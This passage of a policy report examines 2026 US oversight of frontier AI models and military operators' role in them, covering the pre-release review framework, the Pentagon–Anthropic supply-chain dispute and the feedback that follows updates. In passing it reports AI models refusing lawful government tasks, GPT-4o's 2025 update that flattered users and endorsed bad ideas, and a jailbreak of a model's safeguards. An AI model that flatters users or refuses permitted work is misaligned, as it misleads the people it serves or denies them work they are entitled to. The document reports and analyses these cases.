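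Elsewhere, the order requires the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. These provisions would help operators defend themselves, but neither provides for consulting them on whether a model is ready for release. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a utility couldn't sue under it over being left out.

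The benchmark covers only hacking ability, so a model could misread the time in every scout's message without giving the NSA any reason to designate it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an August 2026 article by the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy, points out another gap, which is that reviewers look at single models, while many risks come from the systems that people build out of them. In the brigade's case, nobody in the federal review would see the model working with the ranking rules.

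### What is known about the framework

Officials met the 1 August deadline for the framework but didn't publish it. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered.

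Companies don't have to disclose whether they take part in the White House framework for testing AI models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review. OpenAI began a phased rollout on 3 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). One known participant is too few to judge how well the framework works.

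Under an older and better-documented arrangement, a testing centre in the Commerce Department examines models before release. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to this by May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. But by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally.

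Several developers limited or cancelled a release in 2026, and the government forced one withdrawal.

| Model | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations had access from April and about 150 more from June | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Users lost access for 19 days from 12 June | The Commerce Department, through export controls |
| GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners got it on 26 June, about two weeks before its broad launch | OpenAI, at the government's request |
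| GPT-6.1 Astra | The October launch never took place | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Only some US organisations got it | Anthropic |

No hospital, utility or military unit had to agree to any of these decisions. De Mooy writes that customers of Fable 5 discovered "without warning" that a government decision could switch off a supplier they depended on.

Operators outside the United States may wait longer for warnings about new models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models before the UK's AI Security Institute does. The British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but had not received Mythos 5.1. A British utility that relies on the institute would therefore receive warnings later than an American one, or not at all.

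### The government as tester and as customer

The NSA also wants to use the models it tests. In August 2026 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was seeking "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). He was talking to developers about the testing programme, and he wanted the agency to buy and deploy AI faster. A separate directive in June told defence and intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their staff quickly.

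An agency that is both a model's security tester and its customer may be lenient if its own staff are waiting for the model. It needs to find out what an attacker could do with the model, and may recommend more time as a result, but it also needs to know whether the model helps its analysts, and usually wants it soon. Developers may also find it hard to refuse. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note for the law firm Skadden, that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts.

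Combining the jobs has some advantages, since people who use a model every day notice faults that a hacking test would miss. But the NSA's analysts are only one kind of operator. The targeting officer also works for the Pentagon, and the order doesn't require the NSA to consult her or pass on what she says. The agency could separate the jobs by having one team test security and another collect users' complaints, which the developer could often read without a security clearance.

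### Whether trusted partners can delay a release

Mythos Preview is the main precedent for giving a model to defenders first. Anthropic offered it through Project Glasswing, an early-access programme that grew from roughly 50 organisations to 200 on the day Trump signed the executive order, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI announced its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May.

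Mythos had identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, so defenders had good reason to want it early. It is much less clear what they told Anthropic about a wider release. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models* reported that the company said the expansion followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with the government and its partners. The partners' experience may well have influenced that decision, but it's unclear from the statement whether any of them wanted Anthropic to wait.

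Suppose a utility with early access uses a model to find a flaw in a relay, a device that cuts the power when a line fails. Forty other utilities use the same relay. The manufacturer can write a patch in two weeks, but engineers can install it only during planned shutdowns, and the last of these is ten weeks away. The developer plans to release the model to everyone in four weeks. For six weeks after the release, an attacker could use the model to find the same flaw in unpatched relays.

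Under the order, the utility can report the flaw to the clearinghouse, warn the manufacturer and isolate its own relays. It can also ask the developer to wait, but the developer doesn't have to reply. Early access therefore lets infrastructure companies prepare for a release but gives them no power to delay it.

It would help to require the developer to tell the utility within five working days whether it will postpone the release, block questions about such relays or go ahead, and why. A rule could also allow a 14-day pause when several partners report the same danger, with the pause ending unless an official has legal grounds to extend it. This would be safer than giving every partner a veto, because with 200 partners at least one would nearly always want another month, and some might compete with the developer.

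Much also depends on who becomes a partner. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access in August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. The order mentions rural hospitals, but the country has about 6,000 hospitals, many with few security staff. A small hospital might gain more from a patch that a large partner helped produce than from access to the model itself.

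### Former officials and well-placed callers

Developers have also recruited people with military and intelligence experience. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the NSA and US Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 and became a member of its safety and security committee. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In August 2025, Anthropic set up a national security advisory council that included former senators and former senior officials.

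A general who has defended military networks will ask questions that other directors might not think of, and a committee that can delay a release has more power than any panel of users described so far. But no operators chose Nakasone to represent them, and he has no published duty to consult them or report back. As a director, he is responsible to OpenAI. His experience also gets older every year, as does that of the requirements officer who flew fighters a decade ago.

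Personal contacts can have a large effect even without a formal channel. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, the June export controls came about after another company found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and told administration officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations. The memo cites a Wall Street Journal report that traced the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and officials. The warning may have been justified, but a rural hospital's IT manager who found the same jailbreak would probably not have reached anyone who could act on it.

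A company could make a board committee part of a formal channel by putting the committee's duties towards operators in writing. The committee might have to read a summary of operators' test results before each major release and record its answer to any serious objection. Companies will soon have a chance to try this. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. None of these milestones mentions users, but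 a company could put users on the committee's agenda without anyone's permission.

### Voluntary review, mandatory review or none

Voluntary review has support from the software industry. Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, told TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026)

 readers, through a press release, that the order's phased approach would put critical infrastructure first. Companies can start straight away, without waiting for Congress, and officials can change the tests as models change. The main weakness is that a developer can stop cooperating at any time.

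Critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written for the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the export controls placed on Anthropic ten days after the order served as a threat to every other developer. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request, then waited for what Axios called a "green light". That sequence makes it plausible that OpenAI was pressured, though it might have agreed anyway. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

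Sexton would make review mandatory, as it is for medicines and nuclear plants, and would give trusted defenders of infrastructure first access. Either the Commerce Department's centre or government-licensed private auditors could do the reviews. The centre could use classified information more easily, but agencies can be slow and a president could interfere. Private auditors might be quicker and more independent of the White House, but the developers would pay them. Sexton also wants at least $100 million a year for the centre, which gets $10 million, according to the Associated Press. Without the extra money, legally requiring developers to submit every frontier model would mostly create a backlog of models awaiting review.

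Outright opposition to any review is harder to find in the debate over the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, came close when he warned that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The White House has excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, so an opponent could add that review would delay only the models whose makers can still monitor users and cut them off. This is a good objection to long delays, but it is less persuasive against a short review of the most capable closed models, because even a few weeks' lead gives defenders time to patch vulnerabilities.

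The length of that review matters to developers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 about 11 weeks later, in mid-November. A full 30-day review would take up more than a third of that time, though the actual delay could be much shorter if officials worked alongside the company's own testers. De Mooy proposes a fixed time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why.

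Both left and right have objected to the framework's secrecy. More than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Officials had previewed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, since developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold. But the government could still publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified.

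Secret rules also make favouritism hard to disprove. Sexton notes that GPT-5.5 had capabilities similar to Fable 5's but was treated very differently. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election and refusing the other. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would make such choices easier to challenge, whether review was voluntary or mandatory.

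Most of these safeguards are for developers, who could appeal against a decision about their own model, so operators would gain less from them. De Mooy's test of a fair process is whether a developer, a member of Congress or a business customer could find out what makes a model covered, how long review can last and who gets early access. A hospital that could answer those questions would at least have notice of a release and could plan its patches and staff training around it.

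## Who decides when operators and developers disagree

Suppose drones attack the brigade in such numbers that its targeting officers want the tool to choose targets and fire without waiting for them. The developer of the frontier model inside the tool refuses, because the model sometimes mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The officers and the developer already understand each other, so another meeting won't help. The army and the developer should agree before an attack on who decides in such cases.

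### Four claims to the last word

The Pentagon holds that the government decides, within the law. In a post quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company." Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for a conservative think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that troops face when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a product they depend on. Presidents also answer to voters, unlike company chief executives. But the government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret.

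Anthropic argues that a developer may keep control over a few uses of its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes emails and a public statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that Anthropic understands its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that some uses are beyond what the models can do safely.

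Others would rely on an independent tester or regulator. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes closer oversight of any system that meets two tests. The system must depend on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets, and it must contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises a person. The brigade's tool would meet both, whether or not the army called it autonomous. A regulator with enough staff and independence is hard to find, since the Pentagon's test office has lost nearly half its civilian staff.

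Finally, the legislature could set limits in advance. OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI and says that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Legislators can settle a question in public before anyone's life depends on the answer. But they are slow, and judges may later have to apply a law to a situation that legislators never imagined.

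None of these answers gives operators the final decision. That is probably right in the brigade's case, because officers under attack would be weighing their own lives against those of the people on the bus.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The first two answers came into conflict in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the California order, and neither side disputed most of it. The terms for the Pentagon's work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

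In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as part of a new deployment. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but wanted to keep those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei wrote to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

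Two episodes made officials more suspicious. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Press accounts in the court record identified it as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The requirement to call is more serious, because no commander can phone a supplier for permission during an attack. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its two limits.

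Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He said that if Anthropic didn't accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

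Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth made two formal designations under different laws, and the Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language, and commented, "I think we are very close here."

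Removing Claude was slow. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were fast-tracking the last of the move off Anthropic.

### Two laws and one verb

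Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. In April the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) declined to suspend the other designation, because it didn't want judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The two courts also reached opposite conclusions in their final rulings.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
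|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which covers the Pentagon's sensitive information systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage the system, maliciously add a function, or otherwise "subvert" it | The same first two, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" the product |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
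| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost, 2-1 |

Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalties. She found that the Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo warning of hidden ways into deployed models. The government's lawyers had since backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that the government couldn't trust Anthropic, largely because of what the company had said to the press.

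The appeals judges applied a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that it didn't matter that Anthropic did this openly and with "noble intentions". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, in the majority's view, the law concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, regardless of the supplier's reasons.

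Katsas then considered the danger to troops. Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contractual limits through training, and Claude had already refused some tasks for government users. The argument over the overseas operation had left officials unsure how the model would behave in the next operation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage".

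This worry applies even if Anthropic has no hidden off switch, because a vendor has its influence before deployment, when it decides what the next model will and won't do. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it for operations. Testing should catch a refusal that comes up every day, but it could easily miss one that appears only in an unusual emergency, which is the kind a commander has most reason to fear.

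The fear is therefore reasonable, but it isn't a strong reason to single out Anthropic, because leading developers generally train their models to refuse some requests. The best-documented refusals in Lin's order were also minor. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

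Requiring the developer to give notice would deal with much of the danger. The developer could list the kinds of request that each version is trained to refuse, and the brigade's officers could try them in an exercise before the army fielded that version. The judges accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude altogether instead of slowly reviewing every system that used it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and thought Congress was worried about hostile and deceptive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a security threat. The National Law Review adds that the ruling could cover a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay, or one that can send out updates.

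Neither court said the Pentagon had to buy Claude with the limits attached. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendor, and Anthropic's own lawyer told the appeals judges much the same, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The judges were deciding how severely the government may punish a supplier after a disagreement, not who should control a model's safeguards.

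The appeals ruling could still make developers less candid. A company that knows its model confuses buses with troop carriers may hesitate to write a contract that prohibits using the model to tell them apart if it could lose all its defence business as a result. The targeting officer would then have one fewer source of warning.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the panel had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case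 Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample.

The designation still stands, and the two sides still describe the limits differently. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic forbids using its software for weapons development. RedState, an outlet sympathetic to the administration, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted.

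### OpenAI's agreement and the January strategy

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes limits that look similar to Anthropic's. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. CDO Magazine reported that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract. OpenAI also told the government that it shouldn't designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

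The contract combines these limits with the clause that Anthropic refused. According to SQ Magazine, it lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where human control is already required. If the government relaxed those requirements, the bar would cover fewer cases. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even if the government changed its rules.

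OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. It runs the model only in the cloud, never on a device such as a drone, so the model is poorly suited to a weapon that must keep working when jamming cuts its connection. OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other protections around the model, and keeps employees with security clearances involved in the deployment. OpenAI argues that this makes its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. The argument has some merit, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

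The cleared employees could also help operators. A targeting officer can't send a classified scout message to an ordinary support desk, but she could show it to an engineer with clearance. For this to work, the contract would have to let her contact him and require him to reply.

The arrangement also seems at odds with the appeals ruling. A company that runs the filters daily has more influence over a working model than Anthropic had over a copy it had already handed over. Under the majority's definition, adjusting those filters might count as manipulating the product. The Pentagon has no reason to say so while OpenAI accepts its terms. But if the filters blocked a lawful request, the Pentagon could reopen the dispute by citing the clause on lawful purposes, and OpenAI could cite its discretion over the filters.

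The Pentagon's insistence on that clause comes from Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memo of 9 January 2026. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, under a heading that rejected "utopian idealism" about responsible AI. He also wanted the newest models deployed within 30 days of their public release, and treated moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment.

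Thirty days is about two of the brigade's development cycles. If connecting the new model took one cycle, the targeting officers would have one left to try it. A strategy that removes a developer's limits and also shortens the operators' trial relies heavily on commanders to notice problems.

### Leaders who speak for the troops

Both sides have claimed to act in the troops' interests. Hegseth wrote that "warfighters" would never be hostage to the whims of technology companies. After the appeals ruling, Michael posted that troops would "sleep better" knowing that no private company could insert its opinions into the chain of command. Neither man cited evidence that he had consulted the troops.

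The court record contains a little about users. An Anthropic witness said that, outside the argument over usage limits, the company had received only positive feedback on Claude's performance from government customers. The government did not dispute this, but the claim comes from the vendor, and "customers" may mean programme offices rather than users. The refusals at the disease control agency show that safeguards do get in users' way, although nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the matter.

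Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They can speak more freely than anyone still serving, but, as with retired generals on company boards, few of them are likely to have used a tool like the brigade's.

No public survey seems to ask serving operators which limits they would want. Their answers would probably differ. A crew facing a swarm of drones might want software that fires on its own, while an intelligence analyst might welcome a model that refuses to search the messages of people she isn't supposed to watch. The Pentagon could find out by surveying operators anonymously about concrete cases. A general question about "all lawful uses" would mostly measure whether they like their own leaders.

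### Whether operators want safer systems

People who depend on a system do not always ask for it to be safe, though much of the case for a formal channel assumes they will. In 2011 Southwest Airlines ordered the Boeing 737 MAX under a contract that required Boeing to take at least $1 million off the price of each aircraft if pilots of the older 737 needed simulator training to fly it. The majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described the contract in their September 2020 report on the aircraft.

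Southwest had an ordinary business reason for the clause, since simulator sessions are expensive and take pilots away from passenger flights. But the clause gave Boeing a strong incentive to present the MAX as nearly identical to its predecessor. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

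According to the committee's report, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and considered the result catastrophic. The following year, Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS as an addition to an existing function, because a new function might bring more certification work and more training. Boeing later got permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Two MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, after MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

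The clause was a stronger way to influence a developer than anything in the Pentagon's user agreements, because it was in the contract, came early and had a price attached. A customer can therefore have formal, timely and effective influence over a product and still make it more dangerous.

But the customer was an airline, which is a deploying organisation, and the operators were its pilots. Southwest's pilots' union sued Boeing in 2019, alleging that the company had misled them about the aircraft. Southwest also can't have weighed the danger of MCAS when it signed, since Boeing was still designing the aircraft. The clause wasn't Boeing's only reason to avoid simulator training, because it wanted to spare all its customers the training in order to compete with Airbus. Airlines didn't all want the same thing. Messages that Boeing gave to Congress show that Lion Air, which suffered the first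 crash, asked about simulator training in 2017, and that a Boeing pilot talked the airline out of it.

The example is therefore better evidence against assuming that operators want what their employer wants than against listening to operators. In several of the military accidents, people with operational experience had rightly asked for more safety. Matt Jaffe had wanted the altitude indicator that the Vincennes lacked, and pilots had feared Patriot radars before 2003.

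Even so, operators sometimes want to remove a safeguard, and they can misjudge its value because each of them rarely sees it prevent a mistake. Suppose the brigade's tool makes an officer take a second look at every target, which takes 30 seconds per target, or 100 minutes a day for 200 targets. If the second look catches one wrong target in every 2,000, it prevents a mistake about once in ten days. With 12 officers sharing the work equally, each sees it prevent a mistake about once in 120 days, or once in 2,000 checks, and most people would come to regard it as a nuisance.

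Operators usually know best what confuses them, slows them down or frightens them, but they are less able to judge rare events and harm to people they never meet. Under the draft user agreement, one officer's report of a danger is enough to get a quick answer. But a request to remove a safeguard should wait until a tester has measured what the safeguard catches.

Soldiers can fairly complain that this rule would make safeguards easier to add than to remove. Thirty seconds is a long time when a missile is on the way, and a slow tool can get people on its own side killed. The test should have a deadline, perhaps two weeks, and the tester should count the losses the second look could cause through delay as well as the mistakes it prevents.

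### Matching decisions to the people who know most

It would be better to divide final decisions between operators and developers according to who knows most and who has to answer for the result. Much of the argument mistakenly treats final authority as a single power. The Pentagon is right that a supplier shouldn't approve missions, but a model doesn't become reliable because a buyer wants it to be, as Anthropic rightly says.

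| Decision | Who should make it | What the others should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Which uses are forbidden to everyone | The legislature | A chance for operators, developers and people at risk to give evidence first |
| Whether to sell a model for a lawful use | The developer | The limits and the reasons for them, before anyone signs |
| Whether a version is reliable enough for a task | An independent tester | The results, with a chance for operators to add their own test cases |
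| Whether to field that version, and for which missions | The deploying organisation | Written answers to operators' objections |
| Whether to reject a suggestion or switch off a function during an operation | The operator | A report afterwards |

In the drone attack, the targeting officers could turn off the tool but couldn't enable automatic firing. The developer could refuse to supply its model for automatic firing, as long as it had told the army so before the contract began. A tester would have measured how often the model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. If the army thought that error rate acceptable and found another supplier, it could use automatic firing unless Congress had forbidden it.

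This division would have helped with only part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because the company's two limits rest on different grounds. The limit on autonomous weapons rests mainly on the claim that Claude would make deadly mistakes, which a developer has the expertise to judge and a tester can check. The limit on surveillance rests partly on a similar claim, since Amodei warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But the greater fear is that Claude would work as intended. How closely a government may watch its citizens is a matter for Congress, which hasn't yet written rules for what AI makes possible, and Anthropic's engineers have no special authority over it.

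People can reasonably disagree about what a developer should do until Congress passes a law. Some think a company that enforces its own limit is making policy that belongs to elected officials. Others think it is only declining to sell something, as any business may, and that if it waits for Congress, the surveillance could already be under way by the time a law passes. The second view seems stronger while the government can use another supplier, as Hegseth told Amodei it could. If only one company made a model good enough to stop the drones, its refusal would in effect bind the whole army, and soldiers would have a much better reason to object.

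## Feedback, updates and withdrawal after release

The draft user agreement for the brigade's tool covers 26 weeks of development. The tool could stay in service for years after that, and its frontier model could change several times a year. An officer who has learned to work around one version's faults may face different ones after the next update.

### The same task, a different answer

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 released three months apart. The March version correctly identified whether a number was prime 84 per cent of the time, and the June version 51 per cent. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to work through the steps when instructed to. Those models are long obsolete, but a company that builds a product on somebody else's model still depends on instructions that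 a later version may follow differently.

Tests before release don't always catch such changes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. The results of the company's tests and a trial with a sample of users had looked good. A few expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said one contributing cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers.

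More feedback is not always better. If the brigade's tool learned from which suggestions officers accepted, it would gradually learn to make suggestions that tired officers approve. A written report that a particular truck had left an hour earlier is much more useful than a rating.

### The case for treating feedback as a resource

In September 2026, Defense One reported on a paper whose two main proposals are that the armed forces should treat what operators learn in the field as a strategic resource and should view software as continually developing rather than finished (Hlad, 2026, *Treat operational feedback as a strategic resource, new paper argues*).

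The second idea dates back to at least 2019, when the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called software an "enduring and evolving capability" in a draft report. After seven years of broad agreement on this, it is more useful to ask who has to act on the feedback.

*Why the last tactical mile is crucial to acquisition reform* (2026), a Military Times opinion piece from the same month, argues that lessons from the field should shape requirements instead of being collected as comments after a system is in use. It recommends sending trained analysts to watch equipment being used. The writer's organisation employs such analysts, which is a reason for some caution.

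Better evidence comes from Ukraine. Buzzard (2026), in *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*, draws on more than 30 trips he made while leading the American and NATO commands that support Ukraine. He saw company engineers quickly modify their systems in response to reports from the front, and he stresses that Russia is adapting too. Lord and Patt, in *Compiling Advantage*, report that Ukrainian drone units with their own programmers reach about 50 per cent efficiency, while units that have to send feedback to the original manufacturer struggle to reach 20 per cent.

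That gap probably overstates the value of quick feedback, because a unit that has managed to recruit programmers is likely to have better pilots and commanders too. It also comes from comparing local repair with a slow channel, so it is weak evidence about a manufacturer that answers within days. But according to Lord and Patt, countermeasures appear only about two weeks after a new weapon reaches its peak, so a repair that takes a month to deliver would usually arrive too late.

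### From a report to a notice

Suppose the brigade's clocks run three hours ahead of universal time. A scout writes that he saw a truck at 9:00, meaning local time. The toolmaker has just switched to a new version of the frontier model, which reads this as 9:00 universal time, or noon local time. So at noon, the tool ranks a three-hour-old sighting as new. Engineers who tried the model in London in January would not have seen the fault, because local and universal time are the same there in winter.

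An officer who notices an error needs to be able to report it in about a minute. The tool should automatically attach the version numbers, the message and the ranking, so that she only has to add what was wrong and whether anyone acted on it. Without the version numbers, a programmer may test the wrong model and find nothing.

Next comes triage, when somebody decides how dangerous the fault is and where it lies. They should judge severity by the harm the fault could cause, not by the number of complaints. The quickest way to locate the fault is to run the same message through last week's version. If that version gets the time right, the update caused the problem.

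A historical study supports putting a person or office in this position. In *Detecting the Need for Change*, Hunzeker and Harkness examine how the British Army adapted on the Western Front and in the Southern Cameroons. They argue that formal feedback loops help an army notice that it is failing, and work best when they filter information as well as distribute it. If an army forwards every complaint to everyone, nobody will have time to read them all.

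The draft agreement allows three working days for a reply to a report like this one. Simply replying "check all times by radio until further notice" on the first afternoon would remove most of the danger before anyone writes any code.

The toolmaker can then fix the fault by rolling back to the previous version, perhaps within an hour if it kept that version ready. It can also add a rule that converts all times before the model reads them, which might take a day. Only the frontier model's developer can retrain the model itself, which could take weeks if the developer agrees at all.

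Other brigades also need a notice that gives the affected versions, the size of the error and what to do until it is fixed. The Army's 1991 warning to Patriot crews omitted how many hours of continuous running made the system unsafe. A notice that the tool "may misread some times" would be similarly vague. The programme office should also keep the notice on file for later buyers, since the agencies GAO studied had no policy for recording such lessons.

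The owners of connected systems should get the notice too. In *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Guertin, Schmidt and Robert (2026) warn that systems once tested in isolation now depend on one another, so one faulty line of code can cause trouble across the force. If the tool passes its wrong times to an artillery planner, officers who have never opened the tool could act on them.

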